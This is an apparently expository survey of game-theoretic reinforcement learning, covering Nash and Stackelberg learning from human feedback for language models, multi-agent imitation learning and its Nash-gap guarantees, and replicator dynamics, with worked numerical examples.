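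For the inspection robot, the cost player's choice amounts to a prediction q of how the robot divides its time, and the payoff simplifies to Σ d log q. The robot's reward for visiting a room is −log q, so the reward is higher in the room where the cost player expects it less. If the robot spent four of the first five days in A, the best prediction is 80% for A and 20% for B. The reward is then 0.22 in A and 1.61 in B, so the robot goes to B until the visits even out. Its policy is deterministic every day, and only the average over days approaches the even split. At equilibrium the cost player predicts 50% for each room, the reward is 0.69 in both, and every policy is optimal, so knowing the equilibrium costs is not enough to recover the right policy.

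Zahavy and colleagues' algorithm therefore returns the average over rounds. With standard no-regret rules, its distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. To get within ε of the optimum, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples if the policy player nearly solves each round's problem, and 1/ε² if it makes a single update per round. The 1/ε² figure holds when the cost player knows exactly how often each policy visits each state. If the cost player has to estimate this from fresh samples every round, the total is again on the order of 1/ε³.

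If f measures the distance to an expert's occupancy measure, the result is the apprenticeship game of the previous section. Constrained reinforcement learning also fits this form. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route that earns a reward of 10 and causes 4 units of wear, and a slow route that earns 6 and causes 1. Average wear may not exceed 2. The second player now sets a penalty μ for each unit of wear, and the robot's payoff is its reward minus μ × (wear − 2). The robot does better on the fast route if μ is below 4/3 and on the slow route if μ is above 4/3. The best permitted policy takes the fast route one time in three and earns 7.33 on average. The robot is indifferent between the routes when μ is exactly 4/3, so once more the equilibrium penalty does not determine the mixture. The policy meets the wear limit only on average, since every trip on the fast route exceeds it.

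### The worst permitted environment

In robust reinforcement learning the second player controls the environment. The designer often has only an estimate of how the environment behaves, so they specify a set 𝒫 of environments that they consider possible and look for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

Suppose a short route crosses ice and gives a reward of 10 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it slips, while a long route always gives 7. If the estimated chance of slipping is 10%, the short route looks better, with an expected reward of 9. If the chance could be as high as 40%, the short route's expected reward could fall to 6, so the robust policy takes the long route. It gets at least 7 in every permitted environment, but gives up an expected reward of 2 if the original estimate was right. The guarantee no longer applies if the true chance of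 slipping lies outside the permitted set.

With many states, the difficulty depends on how the set is built. If the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over P(· | s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

which is the usual equation with one extra minimisation. But separate choices can be too pessimistic. An adversary could put ice on one stretch of road and melting tar on the next, though no single day has both. Requiring one consistent kind of weather removes such cases, and it also removes the simple equation, because the worst choice at one state now depends on the others. Nor does the duality argument above help in general. It keeps the set of possible occupancy measures fixed, and a change in the environment's dynamics changes that set.

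### Two policies and a preference

Language models learn from a different kind of feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to a prompt. A reward model then gives each answer y a score r(y), usually under the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))),

and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. The formula works like chess ratings, and it assumes that one number per answer accounts for every comparison.

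That assumption can fail even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward that fitted these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

The reward model still assigns each answer a score. If the data cover all three pairs equally, the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison. If the data lack comparisons of A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

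Munos, Valko and colleagues drop the score in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and use the comparison probabilities directly. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred to the other's. The row policy's payoffs for the cycle are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

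These preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, except that the favoured answer wins only two thirds of the time. A policy that always answers A loses to C with probability 2/3, which gives it a Nash gap of 1/6. A policy that answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each still loses to C with probability 0.54. Only the equal mixture loses to no answer more than half the time. It wins against any answer with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, so it is the equilibrium.

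Munos and colleagues argue that this solution reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a reward does. In their example, three groups of raters each have one strong opinion, and their combined preferences also form a 2/3 cycle when the groups are equal in size. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, the equilibrium probabilities shift slightly, to 35%, 35% and 30%. The policy that maximises a fitted reward instead gives a single answer every time, and that answer changes if the imbalance reverses.

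The argument is sound for cycles but does not extend far beyond them. If one answer beats every alternative by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, and the 49% who prefer an alternative never get it. Even in the cycle, the equal mixture gives each rater their last choice a third of the time.

In practice both policies are versions of one language model. Munos and colleagues add a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the policy near answers that the preference model was trained on and makes the equilibrium unique. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference model.

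Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising online posts, with a large language model as the judge. When the blend gave the reference model a weight of one eighth, the trained model beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. Pure self-play won 48.9%, and a policy trained only against the fixed reference model won 14.8%. The last result fits the point in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) that a best response to one fixed opponent may not hold up against stronger ones. Munos and colleagues do not present the results as proof that their approach is better than RLHF, because the two used different learned models and neither was tuned thoroughly.

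In a conversation with several turns, an early answer affects what comes later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Munos, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extends Nash-MD to this case and proves convergence to an equilibrium when the transitions and preferences are known.

### Letting one policy answer second

In the simultaneous game, neither policy sees the other's answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has the players move in turn. A Leader answers the prompt, and a Follower sees that answer and tries to produce a better one. The Leader maximises the probability that its answer still beats the Follower's. Games with this order of moves are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

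In the 2/3 cycle, the Follower responds to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B, and wins two thirds of the time whatever the Leader does. When the groups are unequal, the Leader has a single best choice. Suppose 40% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The Leader then wins 40% of comparisons with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it always chooses A. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, players choose A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Pásztor and colleagues consider the Leader's lack of randomness an advantage where users need consistent answers.

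Their other argument is about users who ask again. In the equal cycle, a user whose favourite is A has a 56% chance of seeing it within two independent draws from the equal mixture, and 70% within three. If the Follower instead keeps improving on the previous answer, the chances rise to 67% and 100%. But drawing from the equal mixture without repeating an answer would give the same figures. The gain in this example comes from taking earlier answers into account, which a model could do without playing a Stackelberg game.

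The experiments give better evidence that the training matters. Pásztor and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated dialogues, and used a preference model to score the results. The Leader tied with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons, and beat a reward-trained model in 61.3%. The Follower, which had the benefit of a second attempt, beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time and Nash-MD's answers 59.4% of the time. A second attempt alone was not enough, since Nash-MD's revisions of its own answers won only 49.3% of comparisons. The Follower also improved Nash-MD's answers, winning 60.0% of comparisons, although it had never trained on them.

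A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, with a correction for length. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify. The comparison method, DPO, trains the model directly on preferred and rejected answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
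| Starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| DPO from the same start | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The Follower was best on the first test and worst on the second. Part of that drop predates the training, because the starting model's IFEval score fell to 59.9% when revising an earlier answer. For an application that depends on exact instructions, the Leader's first answer would be the better choice.

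### Conditions for convergence

Unlike the proofs for imitation games, Munos and colleagues' proof for Nash-MD covers the last policy and not only the average. It assumes that the algorithm can store a separate probability for every answer. After T updates, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates.

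The regularised equilibrium also differs from the equilibrium of the original game. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and people prefer A two thirds of the time. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy always answers A. With it, the odds of A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/(6τ)). If τ is 0.1 and the reference model is evenly split, the policy answers A 84% of the time. If the reference model instead answers A one time in a thousand, the policy does so about five times in a thousand, so it nearly always gives B, the answer people like less.

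Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They analysed optimistic multiplicative weights, a variant of multiplicative weights that anticipates the opponent's next move. They proved that after an initial phase its last policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. Reaching a gap of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² or 1/δ updates with the earlier methods they compare it with, and log(1/δ) with this one. For δ = 0.01, these are 10,000, 100 and about 5, before multiplying by constants that can be very large.

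The proof allows many equilibria, unlike earlier proofs of a linear rate for this method, but it requires some equilibrium to give every answer a positive probability. The 2/3 cycle meets this condition. The condition fails if the cycle gains a fourth answer that loses to the other three, because no equilibrium uses that answer. Most of the texts a language model could produce are bad answers of this kind, so the theorem as it stands does not cover realistic fine-tuning. The bound on the initial phase also grows with the sixth power of 1/p, where p is the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. For a hundred equally likely answers that factor alone is 10¹², although Chen and colleagues believe the bound is loose. In their simulations, with up to 100 answers, the method reached smaller gaps than its rivals, and the regularised methods levelled off at a gap set by the penalty. Chen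 and colleagues lacked the resources to test the method on a language model.

The sequential game is easier for the Follower, which sees the Leader's actual answer. Its best reply to that answer stays the same when the Leader's policy changes, so the Follower doesn't face the moving-target problem. Pásztor and colleagues' guarantee covers only the average policy. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) proves linear convergence of the last policies for a related algorithm, again with separately stored probabilities and with a penalty on both players.

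All these results take the preference probabilities as given. A learner that has to discover them by asking for comparisons can get stuck, because it only sees comparisons between answers it already produces. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a case in which a standard iterative method needs a number of samples exponential in 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty (τ above). With β = 0.01, their bound implies at least an even chance that the method is still far from equilibrium after nine billion samples. A weak penalty brings the target closer to the original equilibrium but, in such cases, means that reaching it takes impractically many samples. They remove the exponential dependence by deliberately sampling from a policy that exposes poorly explored comparisons.

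### When the preference model is wrong

Without the penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy, including rivals that nobody has trained yet, as judged by the preference model. This guarantee may not hold under the true preferences. If the model estimates that answer A beats answer B 55% of the time but the true figure is 45%, the equilibrium policy always answers A and loses 55% of the time to a rival that always answers B.

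Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, bound the effect of such errors. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. It draws several answers to a prompt, uses the preference model to compare every pair, and picks one answer at random according to the equilibrium of the resulting matrix. Measured by the true preferences, the two players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most 3εC. Here ε is the preference model's typical error on the language model's answers, and C is large if some possible answer is very rare. With ten equally likely answers and a typical error of one percentage point, C is 10 and the bound is 0.3, so no rival can win more than 65% of the time. If one answer has a probability of one in a thousand, C is at least 1,000 and the bound is too large to be informative. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases where the loss is of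 order εC, so a better algorithm could not avoid it in general.

One response is to apply the robust approach to the preferences themselves. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), the adversary picks both the rival policy and the least favourable preference model within a permitted distance of the estimate. If the probability that A beats B could be anything from 45% to 65%, always answering A guarantees a win rate of 45%. Answering B a quarter of the time raises the guaranteed win rate to 46.25%, even though the central estimate favours A.

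Finding the exact worst case can be intractable when a single limit applies to all the comparisons jointly. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an approximate game and prove that the average of its policies converges at a rate of 1/√T. In small simulated games, their policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD on every prompt, and language-model judges preferred its summaries in five of six configurations. The guarantee depends on the permitted set containing the true preferences.

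Formenti and colleagues look for the errors directly with a game. They train several preference models on the same data. A Leader proposes an answer on which the models should agree whatever it is compared with, and a Follower looks for an alternative that makes them disagree. Human raters could then check the resulting pairs. In small experiments with a simulated rater, training raised the share of pairs that had both high disagreement and a wrong average prediction. Models trained on the same data can also agree on a mistake, which this search would miss.

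Even a perfect preference model predicts only what raters prefer. If most raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, the equilibrium policy gives the wrong answer, because a policy that gave the hesitant correct one would lose most comparisons against it.

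## Imitating several experts who respond to one another

Two players who follow tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate in every round, so recordings of their games show only cooperation. Both tit-for-tat and a policy that always cooperates fit these recordings perfectly. Two unconditional cooperators also earn as much as the experts did, 30 each with a discount factor γ of 0.9. But a player who always defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 5 per round, for a discounted total of 50, while no policy earns more than 30 against tit-for-tat. The pair of unconditional cooperators therefore has a value gap of 0 and a Nash gap of 20.

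With one expert in a fixed environment, the two measures always match. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that the difference between the most a single learner could gain by changing its policy and the most the expert could gain equals the value gap. With several agents, the gain from changing policy also depends on how the others react, and the recordings may never show those reactions.

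### A deviation the experts never faced

Tang and colleagues study a mediator that sends each player a private recommendation, as a navigation app does with drivers. They define regret as the most any one player could gain by overriding the recommendations while the others follow theirs. Regret here describes a finished policy rather than a learner's history. If the players choose independently, it equals the Nash gap.

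Suppose one player deviates. Let J(d, C) be the deviator's return when the others are copies and J(d, E) its return when the others are experts. J(C) and J(E) are the same player's returns when nobody deviates. Then

J(d, C) − J(C) = [J(d, C) − J(d, E)] + [J(d, E) − J(E)] + [J(E) − J(C)].

The last bracket is at most the value gap, which ordinary imitation can reduce. The middle bracket is at most zero if the experts are in equilibrium. The first bracket compares how the copies and the experts react to the deviation, and experts who never deviate give no evidence about these reactions.

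Tang and colleagues built a game in which this bracket is almost as large as it can be. Two players share one reward, and each has three actions. Both experts choose a₁ at the start, which leads to a chain of states with no reward. If player 1 chooses a₂ instead, the game moves to a side state. From there, the players can enter a second chain, which gives a reward of 1 per step, but only if player 1 chooses a₂ and player 2 chooses a₁. Both experts would choose a₃ in the side state, so player 1 cannot reach the second chain by deviating alone, and the experts are in equilibrium.

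The copies act like the experts in every state the experts visit, but both copies choose a₁ in the side state. Player 1 can now choose a₂ twice and collect T − 2 in a game of T steps, or 98 in a game of 100. Yet the copies and the experts have identical occupancy measures, so the value gap is zero under every reward function.

Because the players share the reward, this deviation would benefit both of them. The experts are stuck in a poor equilibrium that the copies can leave more easily. The example proves that the Nash gap can be large even when the value gap is perfect. The large Nash gap harms neither player here, but in the zero-sum games discussed below, exploitation harms the other player.

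Multi-agent versions of GAIL, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2018, have the same limitation. In the simplest version, the policy player chooses a joint policy for the group, and the discriminator chooses one shared reward. Tang and colleagues show that the value gap has the same bounds as in the single-expert case, which are order εT for this method and order εT² for cloning the group's joint actions, where ε is the error left after training. But the discriminator has no expert data from the side state, so it cannot penalise what the copies do there. Practice in the environment protects a single imitator from compounding errors, but it does not show how the experts would have reacted.

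Both methods have a weak guarantee even when the recordings cover every state. Let β be the share of time the experts spend in the state they visit least, and let H again be the recoverability, which is large if some mistakes are hard to undo. With either method, the copies' Nash gap can exceed the experts' by an amount of order εHT/β. In a game with 72 states, β is at most 1/72, so this amount is at least 72 times the εHT bound for a single expert whom the learner can query.

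### What perfect matching guarantees

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, ask which kinds of perfect imitation recover an equilibrium. Matching the experts' occupancy measure, which is how often each state and joint action occurs, is enough if the experts visit every state. The occupancy measure determines the policy in every visited state, so the copies act exactly like the experts everywhere, and their Nash gap is zero.

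A game with three states shows that matching only the states is not enough. Two players receive the same reward, each has two actions, and the game starts in a random state. Whenever their actions differ, both get −1. The experts always choose a₁, spend a third of their time in each state and average a reward of 2/3 per step. With γ = 0.9, their value is (2/3)/(1 − γ), or about 6.7. Among the imitators, player 1 always chooses a₁ and player 2 always chooses a₂. They also spend a third of their time in each state, so they match the experts' state occupancy exactly, but they get −1 at every step, for a value of −10.

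If player 2 switches to a₁, the pair behaves exactly like the experts. The switch gains (5/3)/(1 − γ), about 16.7, so the Nash gap is at least that large. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no Nash gap could exceed 20. The value gap is also about 16.7. State matching therefore fails even to reproduce the experts' rewards, regardless of how players react to deviations. This problem affects imitation methods that compare only states, for example because the recordings do not include actions.

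### Small errors and best responses

Imitators learn from finite data, so they never match their experts exactly. A small imitation error gives a small bound on the value gap, but when measuring the Nash gap, it can change which deviation is best.

The problem disappears if each expert's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to anything the others might do, as defection is in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who deviates from the copies can then do no better than return to the expert's own policy, so the analysis needs no information about other deviations. Let ε be the average difference between a player's action probabilities and the expert's in the states the experts visit. The difference adds up the changes in all the probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. For n players, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

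Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)².

With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the Nash gap is at most 0.4. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires an error ε of at most 0.00025.

Few interesting games have dominant strategies, so they also prove a weaker version. Suppose that whenever the other players' policies differ from the experts' by at most ε, a player's best responses differ from its expert policy by at most δ(ε), again averaged over the states the experts visit. They call this δ-continuity of the best response. The bound becomes

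Nash gap ≤ (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)².

Dominant strategies correspond to δ = 0. At the other extreme, when δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is at least 200, but the gap cannot exceed 20. At this discount factor, the bound can rule out possible values of the gap only if δ is below 0.2.

The difficulty remains under this condition, but it is now in δ. In Tang and colleagues' game, the copies make no error in any visited state, yet player 1's best response changes at the first step, so δ does not shrink to zero as the error does. Bergerault and colleagues give another example, in which one mistake in a rarely visited state reverses the best response everywhere.

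Estimating δ requires knowledge of the game. Bergerault and colleagues estimated it for a small game of tag on a two-by-three grid, where they computed the equilibrium and added noise to create imperfect copies. The Nash gap and δ tended to rise together. A stronger bonus for random play made δ smaller, although this does not always reduce the Nash gap.

Computing how good the copies could be is also hard in general. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, even when the whole game is known, finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

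### Why recordings alone can fail

*Learning Equilibria from Data* bounds the Nash gap of cloned policies in two-player zero-sum games using a coverage coefficient C. C is based on games in which the policy that would best exploit the copy plays against the expert. Each state's ratio is how often it comes up in these games divided by how often it comes up between the two experts. If a state has a 50% chance of coming up with the exploiter and a 1% chance between experts, its ratio is 50. C is the largest ratio for one player plus the largest for the other.

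With N recorded games, the bound on the Nash gap is proportional to C/√N. Multiplying C by 50 therefore multiplies the number of games needed for the same bound by 2,500. If the exploiter reaches a state that the experts never visit, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

A better algorithm would not solve this. The same paper constructs a zero-sum game in which any method that uses only recordings has an expected Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), no matter how many recordings it has. (In the zero-sum results, the Nash gap is the sum of both players' possible gains, which is at most twice the larger one.) The result holds even if the learner knows the game's dynamics. This knowledge would help in Tang and colleagues' game, because the copies could steer back to states the experts visited. In the zero-sum game, every combination of actions in the critical state leads to a different unfamiliar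 state, so the learner cannot tell which combination is safe.

This left open whether recordings suffice if they cover every deviation that would be a best response to the experts themselves. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, show with a three-state game that they do not. Player 2 first chooses between a state where nothing happens and one where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. Suppose player 1 wins 3 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An expert player 1 who shows heads half the time wins 1 on average, so an expert player 2 avoids this state and the recordings never show it.

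If the copy of player 1 always shows heads there, player 2 can enter, show tails and win 1. Entering would be a mistake against the expert, so an analysis restricted to sensible deviations from the equilibrium leaves it out. The proof uses two versions of the game, and no single guess suits both, although an even mixture is an easy guess with these payoffs.

The relevant coefficient, C_max, therefore has to cover best responses to every policy the learner might end up with. Freihaut and colleagues prove that reaching a Nash gap of g takes at least on the order of C_max/g² recorded samples. Behavioural cloning needs on the order of C_max²/g², apart from factors that depend on the size of the game. Both grow as 1/g², so no method that uses recordings alone can have data needs that grow more slowly than cloning's as g shrinks. C_max is hard to compute even for a three-by-three grid, so an engineer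 usually can't check in advance whether cloning will work.

### Asking the experts

If the experts can answer questions during training, the learner can find out how they would act in states they normally avoid. BLADES, one of two algorithms by Tang and colleagues, extends DAgger to groups by also querying the experts in the states that the copies reach under each possible deviation by a single player. MALICE, their other algorithm, does not query the experts. It weights each recorded state by how often a deviation would reach it, so the recordings must cover every state. With either algorithm, the copies' Nash gap exceeds the experts' by at most order εHT, without the factor 1/β.

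Both algorithms loop over every possible deviation, which is a rule that assigns an action to each pair of a state and a recommended action. With only 10 states and 3 actions, a player has 3³⁰ deviations, about 200 trillion. Tang and colleagues present the algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to others.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* proposes two algorithms that avoid the loop. MAIL-BRO considers only the most profitable deviation. In each round, an oracle supplies a best response to the current copy, and the algorithm plays the two against each other. It then queries the expert for an action in a state reached during play and adjusts the copy. Because a best response depends on the rewards, which an imitator does not know, the oracle has to be supplied externally.

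MURMAIL replaces the oracle with an opponent that it trains to reach the states where copy and expert disagree most. The expert's answers are enough to estimate the disagreement, so the algorithm does not need the rewards. But it has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem after every adjustment, and its bound on the number of questions grows as 1/g⁸, so halving the target gap g multiplies the bound by 256.

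Freihaut and colleagues' MAIL-WARM separates exploration from imitation. For each state and time step, it trains one player to reach that state at that step while the expert plays the other side. It then runs the resulting policies against the expert, records the expert's actions, and applies ordinary behavioural cloning to the new recordings. The exploration does not depend on the current copy, so the algorithm does it only once. The bound on the number of expert answers grows as 1/g², so halving the gap only quadruples it. No algorithm can achieve slower growth, because even a slightly altered game of matching pennies with a single state requires on the order of 1/g² answers.

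All these algorithms treat each state as unrelated to the others. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each state and action by a list of d numbers, its features. It assumes a linear Markov game, in which the rewards and transition probabilities that each player faces against the experts are linear in these features. Experience in one state then carries over to others with similar features. This helps cloning, because the recordings only need to cover the directions in which the features can vary and can omit states that resemble visited ones.

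The features must still distinguish states that call for different actions. If every state had the same description, coverage would be perfect, but the copy could not learn to act differently in different states.

Viano and colleagues also give an algorithm that queries the experts, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC. It explores by rewarding one player for reaching unfamiliar combinations of features while the expert plays the other side. It then clones the expert's recorded actions. Its bound depends on d and not on the number of states.

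The table below compares the requirements, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions per player. T is the number of steps, or 1/(1 − γ) if rewards are discounted.

| Algorithm | Requirements | Expert samples for a Nash gap of g |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings with finite C_max | T⁴SAC_max²/g² |
| MALICE | Recordings of every state; exponential computation | No count given |
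| BLADES | Expert answers; exponential computation | No count given |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert answers; best-response oracle | T⁴SA²/g⁴ |
| MURMAIL | Expert answers | T¹²S⁴A⁵/g⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert answers | T⁷S³A³/g² |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC | Expert answers; suitable features | T⁷d⁴/g² |

These worst-case bounds are very large. With 72 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and g = 0.1, the MAIL-WARM formula gives more than 10¹⁶ questions. The linear bound is smaller for a game of this size only if d is below about 70. The formulas are more useful for comparing how the algorithms scale than for planning how much data to collect.

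The experiments are more encouraging. Freihaut and colleagues tested a two-player race on a three-by-three grid, which has 72 states. Cloning's Nash gap stayed constant as the data grew, while MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced theirs, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions. On the same grid, Viano and colleagues found that cloning failed with 288 features that treat every state separately and with 80 features based on the players' relative positions. It succeeded with 262 features from a linear neural network, so the number of features matters less than how well they generalise. Their questioning algorithm succeeded with both the 288 and the 80 features, and was faster with the 80.

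They then replaced the fixed features with a neural network and used perfect solvers as experts for two board games. In tic-tac-toe, cloning remained exploitable and the questioning algorithm did not. In Connect4, where the first player can always force a win, they measured how often the learned policy won when it played first. Against an approximate best response, the questioning algorithm won 21% of games and cloning won none. Against the noisiest version of the solver, the questioning algorithm won 97% and cloning won 54%. The questioning algorithm is much better than cloning but still far from its expert, which would win every game as first player.

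### Very large populations

A mean-field game approximates a game with very many identical players, such as drivers in a city. No single player affects the others noticeably, but each responds to how the whole population is distributed over the states. *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) studies imitation in this setting.

If the population affects only the rewards, for instance because crowded places are unpleasant, the Nash gap has almost the same bounds as the value gap of a single imitator: order εT² for cloning and εT for matching occupancy measures. If the population also affects the transitions, as in a traffic jam, the bound for cloning contains the factor (1 + L)ᵀ, where L measures how strongly the population affects them. With L = 0.1 and 100 steps, this factor is about 13,800. The same factor appears if the imitator trains among a population of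 experts, as earlier GAIL-style methods assumed. If the whole population follows the imitator's policy during training, the bound's dependence on T drops to order T². Ramponi and colleagues do not know whether the exponential bounds are tight.

A version of their example shows how errors spread. Everyone starts in a safe state, next to a trap that has no exit and gives a penalty of 1 per step. A careful player falls in with a probability equal to the share of the population already trapped. Experts are always careful, so nobody falls in if everyone is an expert. Among experts, an imitator who steps into the trap by mistake 1% of the time would have about a 9% chance of being trapped after nine steps. If everyone is such an imitator, 99% are trapped by then.

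Over ten steps, the average imitator loses about 3.6 compared with the experts. But one player who stopped making mistakes would recover only about 0.2, because the trapped crowd would pull that player in too. The value gap is therefore large and the Nash gap small, the reverse of the tit-for-tat example. Ramponi and colleagues' simulations count the whole loss as the Nash gap. This does not fit their own definition, because it ignores the crowd's effect on the deviator. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how much the population loses than of how much a deviator could gain.

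### Demonstrators who were not in equilibrium

All of these guarantees except Tang and colleagues' assume that the demonstrators were in equilibrium, which people often aren't. Tang and colleagues instead bound the copies' Nash gap relative to the demonstrators' own. For example, if the demonstrators' gap is at most 3 and the copies' gap exceeds it by at most 0.5, the copies' gap is at most 3.5. The cloning proof in *Learning Equilibria from Data* can be extended similarly, because it drops a term that is at most zero for demonstrators in equilibrium and at most their Nash gap otherwise. Good imitation therefore adds little exploitability, but it doesn't remove the exploitability the demonstrators already had.

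Whether that matters depends on whom the copies will meet. Exact copies of two people who cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma are not in equilibrium. If the copies only ever meet each other, forcing their Nash gap to zero would make both worse off, but if strangers can join the game, the copies are easy to exploit.

Pooling the recordings of several groups can also destroy an equilibrium that each group had. If half the recorded pairs of drivers keep left and half keep right, every pair is in equilibrium. Two copies trained separately on the pooled data each choose left half the time, independently, so they disagree half the time. A mediator that copies the joint behaviour avoids this because it can recommend the same side to both. The problem does not arise in a single round of a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best response to any equilibrium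 strategy of the other.

An imitator that infers rewards also has to know whose reward the demonstrators were trying to maximise. Ramponi and colleagues point out that the first imitation method for mean-field games assumed that the experts maximise the population's average reward. If each expert instead maximises its own reward, the method infers the wrong reward.

Researchers often model people's mistakes by assuming that people choose better actions more often but not always, as if they received a small bonus for randomness, scaled by τ. In an equilibrium with this bonus, each player can gain no more than τ × ln A per step by deviating in the original game, where A is the number of actions. With τ = 0.1 and four actions, that is about 0.14 per step. The model covers random slips but not a systematic misunderstanding of the game.

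The algorithms that query demonstrators require more from people than those that learn only from recordings. Demonstrators must say what they would do in situations they have learned to avoid, and MAIL-WARM requires them to play many games against opponents that behave strangely on purpose. A driver's answer about a near-collision may differ from what the driver would do in one. The experiments above do not test this because the answers came from computed equilibria and game solvers rather than people.

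Mistakes can also make recordings more informative. If a tit-for-tat player occasionally defects by accident, the recording shows the other player retaliating, and a copy that always cooperates no longer fits the data.

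## How reinforcement learners move when they learn together

Unlike the experts in the previous section, reinforcement learners that train together are still working out how to play, and each one's progress changes what the others need to learn. Whether they reach an equilibrium depends on the path their policies take. For some simple learning rules, a differential equation describes this path closely.

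### From Cross's rule to the replicator dynamics

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule for someone who plays the same game again and again. The learner does not need to know the payoffs, or even that there is another player. It keeps a probability π(i) for each action i, draws an action from these probabilities, and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It then makes the following changes, where α is the step size:

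chosen action: π(i) rises by αr(1 − π(i)),

every other action: π(i) falls by αrπ(i).

Any positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, even when the action is poor. The learner improves because larger rewards cause bigger changes.

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, and all payoffs are divided by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1, cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 0.6. With α = 0.1, a round in which the learner defects raises its probability of defecting by 0.03 on average, and a round in which it cooperates lowers that probability by 0.015. Each happens half the time, so the probability rises by 0.0075 per round on average.

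The general calculation has the same two parts. Let Eᵢ be the average reward of action i against the opponent's current policy. The learner chooses i with probability π(i), which raises π(i), and otherwise chooses some other action j, which lowers it. The average change is

π(i) × αEᵢ(1 − π(i)) − Σ over j ≠ i of π(j) × αEⱼπ(i) = απ(i)[Eᵢ − Σ π(j)Eⱼ].

If α is very small, the policy barely moves over hundreds of rounds, and the luck in individual rounds averages out. Measuring time in units of 1/α rounds and letting α shrink to zero gives

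dπ(i)/dt = π(i)[Eᵢ − Σ π(j)Eⱼ].

Under the replicator dynamics, an action's probability grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. Biologists use the same equation for populations whose successful types multiply, and it also describes people who copy one another. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that Cross learning converges to this equation. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated pairs of Cross learners with α = 0.001 in three games and found that their paths followed it closely.

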